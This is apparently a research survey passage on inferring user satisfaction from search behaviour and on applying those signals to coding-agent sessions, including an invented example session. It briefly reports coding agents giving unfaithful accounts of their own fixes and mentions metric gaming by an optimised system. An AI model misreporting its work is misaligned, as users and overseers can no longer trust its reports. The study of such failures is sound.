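With the whole session available, the team's classifier separated struggling from both kinds of exploring with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64% for always answering "exploring". Based on the published scores, the classifier would catch about 348 of the roughly 360 struggling sessions in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 171 of the others, so only about two in three of its flags would be right. Some of the false flags may be sessions that the judges called "exploring with struggle", which the team counted as exploring.

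Knowing the type of session helps somewhat in predicting whether it succeeds. A model that predicted success from the sequence of queries and clicks was right 70.8% of the time. Adding the session type predicted by the classifier raised accuracy to 74.1%, and using the judges' label instead raised it to 76.8%.

### Searches that begin badly and end well

In *Struggling and Success in Web Search* (2015), Odijk, White and colleagues looked more closely at how people recover. They selected Bing searches of at least three queries in which the first two led to no click or only to pages the person left within ten seconds, and found nearly 7.5 million in one week of June 2014. They counted a search as successful if the person clicked a result of the last query and then did nothing further for at least 30 seconds. About 40% met that criterion.

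The 40% figure is rough because the rule treats a last query without a click as a failure, although the results page may have answered the question. The team also tested the rule on 175 pairs of searches. Both searches in a pair began with the same query, but the rule counted only one as successful. Three judges assessed which searcher had done better, and a majority agreed for 142 pairs. In 68% of those, the majority chose the search the rule had counted as successful, in 25% it chose the other one, and in the rest it saw no difference.

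In the paper's example, someone who wanted to watch the US Open golf tournament live typed "us open", then "us open golf", then "us open golf 2013 live", and finally "watch us open live streaming", which led to a page with the video. All four queries came within 48 seconds. The similarity rule would flag the first three as failures, which is correct in that none of them produced the video. But the first query did not specify the sport, the second did not mention watching, and the third gave the wrong year, since this was 2014. The searcher's wording explains these failures at least as well as a misreading by the engine does.

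The team then asked judges to describe what had changed from one query to the next in 659 searches that were successful by the rule. About half of the 1,630 changes they recorded added an attribute, such as a location, or named a particular instance, such as a brand or version. Switching to a related or new task accounted for 14%, and using a synonym or correcting a typing error for only 8%. In searches that recovered, then, people most often supplied information that the earlier query had lacked, and seldom asked for the same thing in other words.

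In the full set of logs, adding a word made up 39% of the changes in successful searches and 30% in unsuccessful ones. Substituting words, correcting spelling, returning to an old query and starting again with entirely new words were all more common in unsuccessful searches. This isn't quite what the plug-in data would suggest, since adding a word keeps queries similar yet was associated with success.

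The two studies may both be right, because they cover different searches. The plug-in data include every rated task that took more than one query, while Odijk and colleagues selected people who had already failed twice, and they inferred success from clicks. People may start again in desperation after finding nothing useful, or change their wording because of a helpful page they read. To distinguish these cases, a program needs data on what happened between the two queries, as well as the queries themselves.

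Timing also makes failure hard to detect during a search. The judges marked the query at which each searcher seemed to turn from struggling to succeeding, and in 62% of the searches it was the last one. Until then, most of these eventual successes would have looked like failures.

### Differences between people

These comparisons all pool many searchers, but people differ in how they behave when satisfied. In Hassan and White's *Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction* (2013), models fitted to individual searchers, or to groups of similar ones, predicted satisfaction more accurately than a single model for everyone.

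A constructed example shows how much such differences can matter. Two people are each dissatisfied with 14% of their searches and type a second query in half of those. After satisfying searches, the first person types a second query 15% of the time and the second, who likes to check things, does so 45% of the time. The precision of a second query as a sign of failure is then about 35% for the first person and 15% for the second. The engine serves both equally well, but a company that compared how often they searched again would wrongly conclude that it served the second person worse.

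*Understanding and Predicting Graded Search Satisfaction* (2015) compared sessions that annotators had rated for satisfaction on a multi-level scale and found that some behaviour did not consistently rise or fall as satisfaction increased.

### An audit by age and gender

*Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) examined whether Bing served some groups worse than others. The researchers had to infer satisfaction from behaviour alone. They used two weeks of logs from 4 million people who had stated their age and gender, and compared groups on four measures: the share of queries followed by a reformulation, the number of clicks, the number of clicks lasting more than 30 seconds, and a model's estimate of satisfaction.

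On all four measures, older people appeared more satisfied than younger ones, and men and women appeared equally satisfied. But the age groups also searched for different things. For example, 30% of older users, compared with 13% of younger users, typed queries meant to reach a particular website, which are usually easy to answer. The team also excluded anyone whose search history did not suggest their stated age and gender. This removed people who search unlike others their age, so it may have exaggerated the differences between age groups.

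The team tried three ways to separate satisfaction from such differences. One was to compare only near-identical situations. They kept queries for particular websites that every group had used at least ten times, and only cases with the same first eight results. They also required the person's last long click to land on the result where most people ended up, as a stand-in for intent. This left 1.2 million of the 32 million page views, and the differences between age groups became much smaller. The method controls well for what people wanted, but it keeps only cases that ended in a long click. This removes most failures, so a group that failed more often could look like the rest.

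Their second method kept a broader range of queries and used a statistical model to adjust for difficulty and topic:

E[Y] = f⁻¹(α + β × X)

Here Y is one of the four measures, X is the difficulty of the query, and f is a function suited to the type of measure, such as a rate or a count. Each combination of age, gender and topic can have its own intercept α and slope β. If α or β differs between two groups for the same topic, the groups behave differently even on equally difficult queries. Older people still had slightly better scores, and for long clicks the gap was wider on difficult queries. But the model does not adjust for intent, so two people who type the same words for different reasons count as comparable.

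For the third method, the team paired page views of the same query by people from different groups and estimated which person was more satisfied. To avoid mistaking habits for satisfaction, they required large differences in the model's satisfaction estimate and in long clicks. They set no such threshold for reformulation, so if only one person reformulated, that alone decided the comparison. Any difference between age groups in the habit of rewording was therefore counted as a difference in satisfaction. Even so, the estimated probability that a person in one age group was more satisfied than a person in another stayed between about 0.48 and 0.53, where 0.5 means no difference.

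Mehrotra and colleagues found the same slight advantage for older people in data from a competing search engine, where they could use only clicks. Because two independently built engines showed the same trend, they suspected that the groups differed in ways their models had missed, rather than in satisfaction.

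## Why people leave a search without clicking

Odijk and colleagues counted a search as failed if its last query drew no click. Search companies also long treated abandonment as failure, and some researchers worked on reducing it. This made sense while a results page was mostly a list of links, because people had to open one to get the information. But engines began to put weather forecasts, share prices and phone numbers on the page itself, so people looking for these no longer needed to click.

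A searcher may leave without clicking or trying another query because the results page has already met their need. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) called this good abandonment in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*. They worked at Google and used its logs to estimate how common it was.

### Judging abandoned queries by hand

The sample came from one week in autumn 2008 and contained only queries that no click or further query had followed within 24 hours. It had 400 phone queries and 400 PC queries each from the United States and Japan, and 1,000 of each type from China. The 24-hour condition excludes queries that people reworded without clicking, which many later studies include.

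The team first read each query without its results and asked whether an ideal results page could meet the need behind it. If it could, they labeled the query a potential good abandonment. An ambiguous query qualified if the page could meet the need under at least one strong interpretation. The team then checked whether Google's actual page met the need. "1 USD in GBP" passed both tests. "Taxi fare nyc from la guardia" passed only the first, because the page did not give the fare. "Free ringtones" failed the first, because the person presumably wanted a download.

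| Potential good abandonments, as a share of abandoned queries | Phone | PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

On average, Google's results page clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of the potential good abandonments on phones and 56% on PCs. Li and colleagues suggest that phone users asked more questions that a results page could answer because opening websites on a phone was slow and awkward at the time. In the American phone sample, 43% of the potential good abandonments were searches for a local address or phone number.

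The team intended the percentages in the table as upper bounds, but based them on guesses about what people wanted. Someone who typed "taxi buffalo" got a list of local taxi firms, which counts as an answer, but may have been looking for a fare. The guesses can also miss people who found what they wanted. One team member, watching IUPUI play basketball, searched for the abbreviation on his phone, read the university's name on the results page and stopped. The team would have classed his query as a search for the university's website, which no results page can replace. The figures are enough to discredit a rule that treats every abandonment as a failure, but they don't show how many of these people were satisfied.

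Some dissatisfaction may not appear among abandoned queries. Local searches made up 26% of the potential good abandonments on PCs in China but less than 3% on phones there. Google often answered these queries poorly, and the team suspected that phone users had given up on them.

Chuklin and Serdyukov (2012), in *Good Abandonments in Factoid Queries*, studied 883 queries to the Russian search engine Yandex that asked for a definition, such as "what is X". They had assessors judge whether the text under each result answered the question, then compared these judgments with three months of clicks. Results pages with better answers got fewer clicks, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.20 depending on how quality was measured. Abandonment had almost no correlation with quality across all queries, but a slightly positive one, up to 0.15, among the 40% of queries with the best answers. Perhaps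 improving a bad page stops some people from giving up, while improving a good page saves others a click, and the two effects cancel out. The correlations are weak, but they are what one would expect if some people leave because the results page has already answered their question.

### Asking people why they left

*Leaving So Soon?* (2012) asked searchers why they abandoned queries, both in a survey about past searches and at the moment of abandonment. According to Abualsaud's University of Waterloo thesis on abandonment, the second method used a browser plug-in that tracked the everyday searches of 186 people at Microsoft and displayed questions whenever they abandoned a query. Survey answers depend on people remembering why they left, whereas the plug-in collected their reasons immediately and also recorded what they had done on the page.

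Satisfaction was a common reason for leaving, but one abandonment in five had nothing to do with satisfaction or dissatisfaction. In Abualsaud's more detailed account, people were dissatisfied in 41% of cases, satisfied in 31% and neither in 27%. The last group includes people who thought of a better query before looking at the results (13% of all cases), decided the search was not important enough (3%), had to stop because, for example, the network failed or the tab closed (1%), or had other reasons (10%).

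The 27% does not match the original paper's one in five, perhaps because the two sources count the "other" reasons differently. Without those reasons, the total is 17%. *Patterns of Search Result Examination* (Abualsaud and Smucker, 2019) gives different figures again for the same study, with about 5% for a better query and 7% for unintentional abandonment, so the exact breakdown is uncertain. If the 41% is correct, a program that flagged every abandonment as dissatisfaction would be right 41% of the time.

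Its precision for misunderstanding would be even lower. Abualsaud gives the example of someone who types "y combinator" to learn about a function in programming theory and gets a page about the startup investor of the same name. That person leaves because the engine misinterpreted the query. Others leave because the results are on the right subject but aren't useful, and some leave even though the right result is on the page.

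Abualsaud and Smucker showed the last case by tracking the eyes of 35 students while they looked up answers to factual questions. For the first relevant query on each question, the researchers usually replaced the results with a page that had either one correct result, at a rank they chose, or none. Students who saw the correct result were very likely to click it. Those who reworded their query instead had mostly not looked far enough down the page to see it. Students also gave up sooner after typing a query that was unlikely to work, as if they expected it to fail. So even when someone leaves dissatisfied, the cause may be the order of the results or the person's reading habits.

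### Touch and reading time

Search engines can't ask everyone why they left, so researchers have tried to infer the reason. The classifiers in *Leaving So Soon?* used the query, the results, the rest of the session and people's actions on the page, including cursor movements. *Context-Aware Web Search Abandonment Prediction* (2014) added how a query related to earlier ones the same person had abandoned, and according to Abualsaud, it did substantially better on the same data.

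Phones have no cursor, so Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, used swipes and reading time. They had 60 people complete five short tasks, such as converting a measurement or finding a sports score, and rate their satisfaction after each one. To estimate how long a person had spent reading an answer, they added up the time it was on screen, weighted by how much of the screen it filled:

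reading time = Σ (seconds in a given view × answer's visible area / screen's visible area)

If an answer fills half the screen for six seconds and then, after a swipe, a quarter of it for four seconds, its reading time is (1/2 × 6) + (1/4 × 4) = 4 seconds. The team also divided this figure by the answer's visible area so that large answers would not automatically score higher.

People who spent longer on answers, relative to the answers' size, tended to be more satisfied, while those who swiped more or had more of the ordinary results in view tended to be less satisfied. Total time on the page was uninformative, presumably because it doesn't distinguish reading an answer from looking for one. All these correlations were weak, with those for swipes and reading time no stronger than 0.3.

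A classifier that combined gestures with query and session data labelled 75% of abandoned queries correctly. Query and session data alone gave 73%, gestures alone gave 70%, and labelling every abandonment bad gave 68%. The combined classifier's "bad" labels were correct 88% of the time, but its "good" labels were correct only 59% of the time.

The way the team labelled single queries probably makes some of these figures look better than they should. Participants rated whole tasks. If a participant was satisfied with a task, the team labelled its last query satisfying and all earlier ones dissatisfying. If the participant was not satisfied, the team labelled every query in the task dissatisfying. Any query followed by another in the same task was therefore automatically labelled dissatisfying. Rewording the query had the strongest correlation with satisfaction of all the recorded behaviours,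 −0.35, but this follows largely from the labelling rule. Classifiers that used data on queries and sessions could also have benefited from the rule.

Williams and colleagues repeated the test on about 3,500 abandoned queries from a digital assistant's logs, with crowd workers as judges. The combined classifier was right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for labeling every query bad. Like the annotators in *Beyond Clicks*, these judges saw the next query, and the first two judges agreed on only 73% of the queries.

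On computers, cursor movements alone have proved a poor guide. In *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements*, Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva (2020) trained a neural network on 107 abandoned searches from an experiment in which participants looked up simple facts. They counted an abandonment as good if the person had noticed the information panel beside the results and found it useful. Given one good and one bad abandonment, the network would rank them correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

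The base rate of bad abandonment, which affects precision, also varies greatly between these studies. Abandonments were bad in 68% of cases in the phone experiment, 55% in the assistant's logs and 28% in the experiment with the information panel. The definition of "bad" differed between studies, but the tasks and pages clearly matter as well.

### Metrics that count good abandonment

In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues found that simple answers, such as the time in another country, satisfied people more often than complex ones, such as news. In the phone experiment, adding information about the answers and results on the page raised the accuracy of predicting satisfaction from 75% to 78%. The team left this information out of their main classifier because the engine controls which answers it shows. If weather answers counted as a sign of satisfaction,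 a system optimised for the metric could improve its score by showing more of them, even to people who didn't want them.

In *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016) added an estimate of good abandonment, based on what was visible on people's screens, to a measure of search success. They tested it on traffic from millions of people in an A/B experiment, which compares two versions of a service on different users. Accounting for good abandonment significantly affected the measure's performance.

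A hypothetical example shows why a company would want such a correction and why it may not be enough. Suppose that out of 100 searches on the old page, 60 end in a useful click and 10 in good abandonment. A new page answers more questions directly, so out of 100 searches, 45 end in a useful click and 30 in good abandonment. Successful searches rise from 70 to 75, while a metric based on clicks falls from 60 to 45.

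Suppose the detector has the error rates of the combined phone classifier, which recognised 78% of good abandonments and mistook 26% of bad ones for good. The corrected metric is then 75.6 for the old page and 74.9 for the new one. The correction removes most of the false decline but still does not show the improvement, mainly because the new page has more good abandonments and the detector therefore overlooks more of them (6.6, against 2.2 on the old page). A company that knew the error rates could adjust for them and recover the true figures, provided the rates were the same on both pages.

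### AI-written answers

*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* tests how well behaviour predicts satisfaction with AI overviews, the summaries that now answer many questions at the top of the results page. The larger of its two datasets contains 6,589 queries from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine, who rated the overview from one to five and gave reasons in a questionnaire below it. The smaller dataset comes from a laboratory study in which 31 people rated the overview after each of 554 queries. Unlike the studies of abandonment, the paper includes searches in which people clicked.

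A click is harder to interpret here than in ordinary search. Someone who opens a result and reads it for more than 30 seconds may be looking for something the overview left out, or the overview may have made them curious about a related subject.

The team therefore had a language model interpret each action using the query, the overview and the text of the pages, and then predict a rating. After the model was trained on part of the commercial data, its predictions for the rest had a correlation of 0.46 with users' ratings and were off by 1.1 points on average. That correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings. In the laboratory study, a model without this training reached 0.41. A simple rule based on clicks and reformulations reached only 0.18 on the commercial data, so the traditional interpretation of these signals transfers poorly.

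Behaviour did add information. Without it, the untrained model's correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.35 on the commercial data and from 0.41 to 0.29 on the laboratory data. But when the model had the behaviour but not the overview's text, its laboratory correlation fell to 0.17, which suggests that behaviour means little without the text the person was reading. The researchers removed reading times, clicks and next queries together, so these tests do not show which was most informative.

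One of their cases shows how a repeated search can suggest the wrong fault. A user searched for "Conference poster layout", kept the overview on screen for 43 seconds and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". One version of the model took the long reading time as a sign that the overview was comprehensive, and the second query as a sign that it had missed the user's need. The user had complained that the overview was too verbose and had not ticked "Not What I Wanted". The full version of the model got this right, taking the second query as a sign that the user had adopted the recommended layout. But across the test data, even the full version identified at least one of the user's stated reasons in only half the cases.

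Someone who reads the overview and leaves provides even less evidence, because there is no click or second query to interpret. By Bayes' rule, how strongly leaving this way suggests failure depends on how often satisfied people do the same.

Suppose that a fifth of searches fail and that people leave half of those without clicking. If the page only lists links and 5% of satisfied people leave without clicking, a search without a click has a 71% chance of having failed. If the page answers more questions itself and 50% of satisfied people leave without clicking, the chance falls to 20%, the same as for any search, so a missing click is uninformative. If 90% of them do, the chance is 12%, and a missing click is evidence of success. The more completely a system answers, the weaker a missing click is as evidence of failure. Similarly, an agent that finishes the whole task may leave a satisfied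 user with nothing more to do or say.

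## Which assumptions of the search methods hold in an agent session

A company could run the similarity rule from *Beyond Clicks* on its coding agent's transcripts, flagging a message if the next one comes within five minutes and the two share at least 35% of the longer one's words. But the rule assumes several things about search: similar wording means the same need, a short gap reflects the person's reaction, one response does not affect the next, asking again takes little effort, people can judge a result at a glance, and a session serves one need.

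### An invented session

In this invented session, a developer who runs a small web shop is working with a coding agent.

| Developer's message | Sent | Agent stopped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Add a date filter to the orders page." | 10:00 | 10:02 | Works as requested |
| 2. "Add a due date filter to the invoices page." | 10:04 | 10:07 | Goal misread: the page filters by date of issue, and the developer doesn't notice |
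| 3. "Email customers a reminder when an invoice is a week overdue." | 10:10 | 10:26 | Goal misread: the reminder goes out a week before the due date |
| 4. "Email the reminder a week after the invoice is due." | 10:28 | 10:31 | Goal understood but badly executed: the agent adds the right schedule and leaves the wrong one running |
| 5. "Still broken." | 10:32 | 10:36 | Fixed |
| 6. "Run the full test suite." | 10:38 | 10:39 | The tests can't start because an outside server is down |
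| 7. "Run the full test suite." | 10:41 | 10:43 | All tests pass |
| 8. "The invoices page filters on the issue date. I asked for the due date." | 10:45 | 10:47 | Fixed |

The next table applies the rule to each pair of neighbouring messages, leaving out function words such as "the" and "to".

| Messages | Words in common | Gap | Flagged? | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 of 6 (0.67) | 4 min | Yes | False alarm: a normal next step |
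| 2 and 3 | 1 of 6 (0.17) | 6 min | No | Miss: misread goal |
| 3 and 4 | 4 of 6 (0.67) | 18 min | No | Miss: misread goal |
| 4 and 5 | 0 of 5 (0) | 4 min | No | Miss: bad execution |
| 5 and 6 | 0 of 4 (0) | 6 min | No | Correct |
| 6 and 7 | 4 of 4 (1.00) | 3 min | Yes | False alarm: an outside failure |
| 7 and 8 | 1 of 8 (0.13) | 4 min | No | Correct about turn 7, but the complaint about turn 2 goes unnoticed |

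The rule raises two false alarms and misses both goals that the agent misread. Because the session was designed to break the rule, it shows how the rule can fail but not how often it does.

The rule allows for typing errors, so it matches "run" in message 7 with "due" in message 8. If the function words stay in, it counts 5 of 11 words in messages 2 and 3 as shared (0.45), which is above the threshold, because it matches "the" with "when" and "to" with "is". Search queries contain few function words, but people write to agents in sentences. Requiring short words to match exactly would easily fix this.

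### Similar wording and the same need

Messages 1 and 2 are alike because the developer wants the same feature on two pages. "Still broken" concerns the same need as the message before it but shares no words with it. Typing "still broken" into a search engine would return useless results, so searchers have to restate what they want. An agent can refer to the earlier conversation, so its users can leave out most of the request.

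*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a third of developers' messages to coding assistants were 50 characters or shorter, such as "Nope, still gray." *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) describes one developer's public log, in which nine consecutive messages concern a list selection that kept disappearing. In seven of them the developer briefly reports that the problem remains, in one they explain when it occurs, and in the last they say it is solved. In another run of eleven messages, nine are reports of no change in almost the same words. A rule that looks for similar messages sent close together would miss the first "still broken", because it doesn't resemble the request. It would flag the second if it came soon enough, because it resembles the first.

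*Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) applied similar tests to a month of logs from Transform Code, a Google tool that changes a selected piece of code according to a short instruction. The tool makes one edit at a time, so it is much simpler than an agent. The researchers paired requests that came within ten minutes of each other and concerned similar parts of the code. About 20% of some 108,000 pairs were word-for-word repeats. The researchers also read about 130 pairs from the same region of code, and around half were for different tasks. For example, a developer might type "rename this" and then "add null check".

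The team treated exact repeats as a sign of dissatisfaction, which is reasonable for a tool that offers a new edit each time. But people also repeat commands to an agent because something else has changed, as in messages 6 and 7, where the server is running again.

Comparing meaning instead of words would fix much of this. A language model that reads the whole conversation can identify that orders and invoices are on different pages, that "Still broken" refers to the reminder, and that the tests failed to start because of a server. But it can also report failures that didn't happen. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. A second pass checked each of the 29,896 episodes it found against the quoted evidence and kept only 16,118 (54%). In some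 of the rejected cases, the model had flagged behaviour that the developer hadn't objected to. In others, it had attributed a fault to the agent that the transcript couldn't establish. Human reviewers accepted 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes, so the approach can work, but only with such a check.

The developer's tone is another possible substitute for word overlap. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a model's ratings of tone matched human labels for 75% of the messages checked. The model often misclassified pasted error logs as negative comments, so the researchers had it extract and rate only the text the developer had written. Tone would probably not help with message 4, which follows a serious misreading but is worded like an ordinary instruction.

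### Follow-ups as normal steering

A developer may send a second message about the same feature because they have more to say, even if the agent understood the first one perfectly. Tang and colleagues provide the best evidence of how common this is. They collected 74,998 messages from 11,579 Cursor and GitHub Copilot sessions that 899 developers had saved to public GitHub repositories between September 2024 and March 2026. Both assistants work inside a code editor.

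A language model gave each message one or more of 20 labels according to what the developer was trying to do. On 400 messages that two researchers had also labelled, its average precision was 0.77 and its average recall was 0.85.

Only 5.9% of messages asked the assistant to build something new, while 24.8% asked it to adjust or refine existing code. Another 7.2% redirected the assistant because its output ran but wasn't what the developer wanted, and 43% of these redirections also asked for a modification. Excluding that overlap, 21.7% of messages asked for a modification without suggesting that the assistant had misunderstood, or about three for every redirection. A program that treated both modification requests and redirections as evidence of a misunderstanding would be right about a quarter of the time.

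Developers ask for part of what they want, look at the result and then ask for more, a pattern Tang and colleagues call progressive specification. Requests for something new made up 15.9% of opening messages but 4.0% of later ones, while redirections rose from 0.7% to 8.4%. The longest run was 27 modification requests in a row. Sometimes the goal had changed, as when a developer asked to convert a program back to a library it had used before. Sometimes the surrounding software had changed, as when a developer had added a field to one part of an application and wanted another part to match.

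The one-quarter figure is rough because the labels record what developers wrote, and a polite request for a change may be a correction. The proportion may also differ for command-line agents, which the team excluded partly because their users hand over larger tasks and let the agent plan the steps. Two thirds of the repositories had a single contributor, so the sample provides little evidence about large companies.

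*SWE-Together* makes a similar distinction in its simulated user, which can redirect the agent, add a requirement, ask a question, have the agent check something external or stay silent. Its designers could separate these actions because they had reconstructed each user's goals from the whole recorded session. A rule that compares two messages lacks that record, and a better similarity measure can't replace it, because the second message often doesn't show whether the developer already wanted what it asks for when writing the first.

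### When to start the clock

A search engine returns results almost at once, so the searcher accounts for nearly all the time between two queries. In the agent session, however, the agent worked for 16 of the 18 minutes between messages 3 and 4, and the developer took two to respond. If the clock starts when the agent stops, message 4 comes after two minutes and the rule correctly flags turn 3. Chen and colleagues likewise treat everything from a user's command until the agent stops as one segment of work.

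Most turns are too short to cause much trouble for the search methods' assumptions about timing. Baumann and colleagues report that the median turn in Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, lasted about 20 seconds and that 90% took less than a minute and a half. One turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. They also report average turns of 6.3 minutes for requests to write code and 3.5 minutes for requests to explain or test it, which are hard to reconcile with the percentiles unless they cover different sessions. The timing assumptions mainly fail on long turns, where a misreading can waste the most work.

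Starting the clock later, when the agent stops, also makes the time limit less useful. In the invented session, every message then comes within three minutes, so the five-minute limit excludes none of them. The rule would flag turns 1, 3 and 6, though only turn 3 is a failure. Agent sessions would need a separate limit.

A long pause may also mean something different in an agent session. A searcher who stays away for twenty minutes may well be reading a useful page, but a developer who does so may be testing the work, repairing it by hand or having lunch. Interruptions need to be analysed separately because the user reacts while the agent is still working.

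### Work that has already changed

A bad results page doesn't affect the next search, but an agent's second attempt starts with the files as the first attempt left them. In the invented session, the agent understood message 4, but the schedule from its earlier misreading was still running. One misreading therefore led to two complaints, "Email the reminder a week after the invoice is due" and "Still broken". A company that counted complaints would overstate how often the agent misread a goal, and it would attribute the second complaint to a turn in which the agent had understood the request.

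People may also ask an agent to undo its changes, which they never need to do with a page of search results. "Put it back the way it was" clearly rejects the result but has little in common with the original request. The agent may have misread that request, or the developer may have seen exactly what they asked for and decided against it.

For the same reason, researchers can't test a second agent by replaying the old messages word for word. *SWE-Together* releases its simulated user's comments only when the new agent's work calls for them, because a complaint about a mistake makes no sense if the new agent hasn't made it.

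The assumption that responses are independent therefore fails, but researchers can partly correct for this. They can group complaints that stem from one mistake into a single episode, as *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* does, and use saved versions of the files to see what each turn changed. The saved versions would show that the faulty schedule dates from turn 3. It would be harder to decide how much of the blame for "Still broken" belongs to turn 4, where the agent could have noticed and removed the old schedule.

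### The cost of asking again

Typing "Still broken" takes even less effort than rewording a search. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers send such messages to see whether the assistant can find the fault on its own, and add detail only if it doesn't. But another attempt may take many minutes and may break something else, so a developer who can fix the problem in thirty seconds has good reason to do that instead of asking again.

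Even with a quick tool like Transform Code, many developers took over after rejecting an edit. Most often they began typing (33.5%), while 24.3% made another request and 20.1% deleted code. A detector that relied on a second request would miss about three quarters of these rejections, although some developers may have asked again later.

Another request was also the next step after 11.9% of accepted edits. By Bayes' rule, if developers accept more than about 67% of edits, most of these further requests follow an edit they accepted:

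0.243 × (1 − a) = 0.119 × a, so a = 0.243 / 0.362 ≈ 0.67

where a is the share of edits that developers accept. Accepted edits can still be faulty, and some people may notice this only afterwards. But a second request, like a re-prompt as a sign of misreading, becomes weaker evidence of rejection as the tool improves.

When developers did ask again for the same task, they usually changed little. The team examined 72 requests that had produced unsatisfactory edits, drawn from exact repeats and from corrections that developers had submitted, and judged only five to be adequate as written. Most often, the requests lacked specifics, such as which type of data to use, or instructions on how to make the change. By that judgment, most of these failures were cases of underspecification. However, the researchers already knew what edit the developer had wanted, which makes almost any short request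 look incomplete.

So the assumption holds for typing but not for waiting or for the risk of further damage. People are probably less likely to ask again when turns are long or when they could easily do the work themselves. If re-prompts fall after a company introduces a slower agent, the cause could be the longer wait rather than better work.

### Judging the result at sight

A searcher who wants a map of Louisiana can see at once that the page shows Los Angeles. The filter from message 2, by contrast, looks right because choosing a date range does shorten the list of invoices. The developer discovers the error only by checking which invoices remain, 38 minutes after the agent stopped. The tests won't reveal the error if the agent wrote them from the same misreading.

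The agent's own report can also mislead. In two cases in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), the user could not have learned from the agent's message that a fix had failed. In one, the agent reported changes meant to fix an error in displaying a session, but the user rebuilt the program, tried it on new data and found it still broken. In the other, the agent reported a fix for a failing check on Windows, and the user later wrote that it was "still failing in CI", the automated checks that run on a separate server.

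*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* classifies 22.6% of its episodes as inaccurate reports by the agent about its own work. An episode counts only if the developer objected, so this figure includes only the inaccurate reports that developers noticed.

A late complaint may make sense only alongside a much earlier request, so that team gave its model whole sessions rather than neighbouring messages. A simpler fix is to compare each message with all the earlier ones and drop the time limit. Message 8 has five of eight words in common with message 2 (0.63), so the rule would find the misread request. It would also flag message 1, which has three of eight in common (0.38), even though the orders page works as the developer wanted. Keeping only the closest match would flag message 2 alone.

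This helps only when the developer eventually complains. If they had never checked the invoices, the transcript would contain two requests for filters that both looked satisfied, and a reader could not tell from the later messages which one the agent had misread.

### Needs and sessions

The assumption that a session serves one need was already weak for search, because search sessions often contain several, as the patent by Klinkner and Jones shows. The invented session contains four: two filters, a reminder and a test run. A program can separate them by comparing meaning, as long as it doesn't treat a need as finished when the developer moves on. By message 8, the developer has returned to the invoices page after working on something else.

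A need can also outlast the session. Tang and colleagues compared the last message of each session with the first message of the next one in the same repository. The next session was more likely than usual to open with the same kind of request that ended the previous one, whatever that kind was. They conclude that developers often start a new session to clear the accumulated conversation while continuing the same task. This evidence is indirect because the labels describe the type of request, not its subject.

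After a user reported that a fix had failed, their next message was about five times as likely as usual to be another such report if it came in the same session, but only about 1.2 times as likely if it came in a new one. The difference is consistent with people restating the whole problem when they start again, since "Still broken" means little to an agent that hasn't seen the earlier conversation.

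A program that treats sessions separately would then record an earlier session that ended quietly and a new one that opened with an ordinary request. Half of the sessions in the study had three messages or fewer, so there are many boundaries between sessions where this could happen. Comparing each session's opening message with earlier requests in the same repository would find some of these re-prompts, but it would also include cases where a satisfied developer returned to extend finished work.

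## Chat transcripts: what the next message says about the last answer

Word-matching rules measure how closely a message resembles an earlier one. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk turn by turn, look instead at what the speaker is doing with each turn. They have described one kind of turn that people use specifically to correct a misunderstanding.

### "No, I meant ..."

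Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, called this turn third-position repair. A speaker says something in first position, the listener's reply in second position shows how they understood it, and the speaker can correct a misunderstanding in third position. In a recording from a civil defence headquarters, a press officer asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He begins to point out shelters, and she tells him she doesn't mean the shelters: "I mean on the roads."

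These repairs have up to four parts, nearly always in the same order. The speaker opens with a word such as "no", accepts any apology or excuse the listener has just made, rejects the wrong reading ("I don't mean that") and gives the right one, usually starting with "I mean". In the last part, speakers mostly contrast the two readings, reword the original, add specifics or explain themselves. They seldom just repeat the original more clearly.

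Schegloff argues that the opening "no" in a third-position repair is not a disagreement, because the speaker goes on to address their own earlier words, not the listener's. In a log, a user who writes "No, I meant the due date" is reporting a misreading, while one who writes "No, the due date is 3 May" is correcting a fact, and the agent may have understood that request perfectly. A plain rephrasing fits all six explanations in the invoice example, whereas in a third-position repair the user, who alone knows what they meant, states it.

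That statement can still mislead. People may write "I meant" about a wish they formed only after seeing the result, and you couldn't tell from the wording. Or their request may have had two reasonable readings. For *No that's not what I meant* (2023), Balaraman, Eshghi and colleagues collected 6,610 third-position repairs to train question-answering systems. All of them respond to answers to ambiguous questions. In one, a person asks for the name of the princess in *Frozen*, the system answers Elsa, and the person writes, "no I mean the name of the younger sister". The film has two princesses, so the system's reading was reasonable. The case resembles the unstated first column in the invoice example.

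The team showed crowd workers the question, the unwanted answer and what the person was supposed to have wanted, then had them write these corrections. The conversations are therefore artificial, but they show how people word a correction when a misunderstanding has certainly occurred. In a sample of 100, 80% were explicitly corrections. The rest could read like new questions, such as "what about the name of the younger sister?" The corrections shared only 28% of their words with a full statement of what the person wanted, so a rule based on shared words would probably miss many of them.

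In real conversations, a misunderstanding may produce no visible correction. In another of Schegloff's examples, a visiting researcher asks a receptionist whether she has a calendar, and she reaches for the one on her desk. He then asks, "Do you have one that hangs on the wall?", and she realises that he wants one to keep. Schegloff classes the second question as a follow-up request, because the researcher did not present it as a correction. In a chat log, the question would look like a user narrowing a request.

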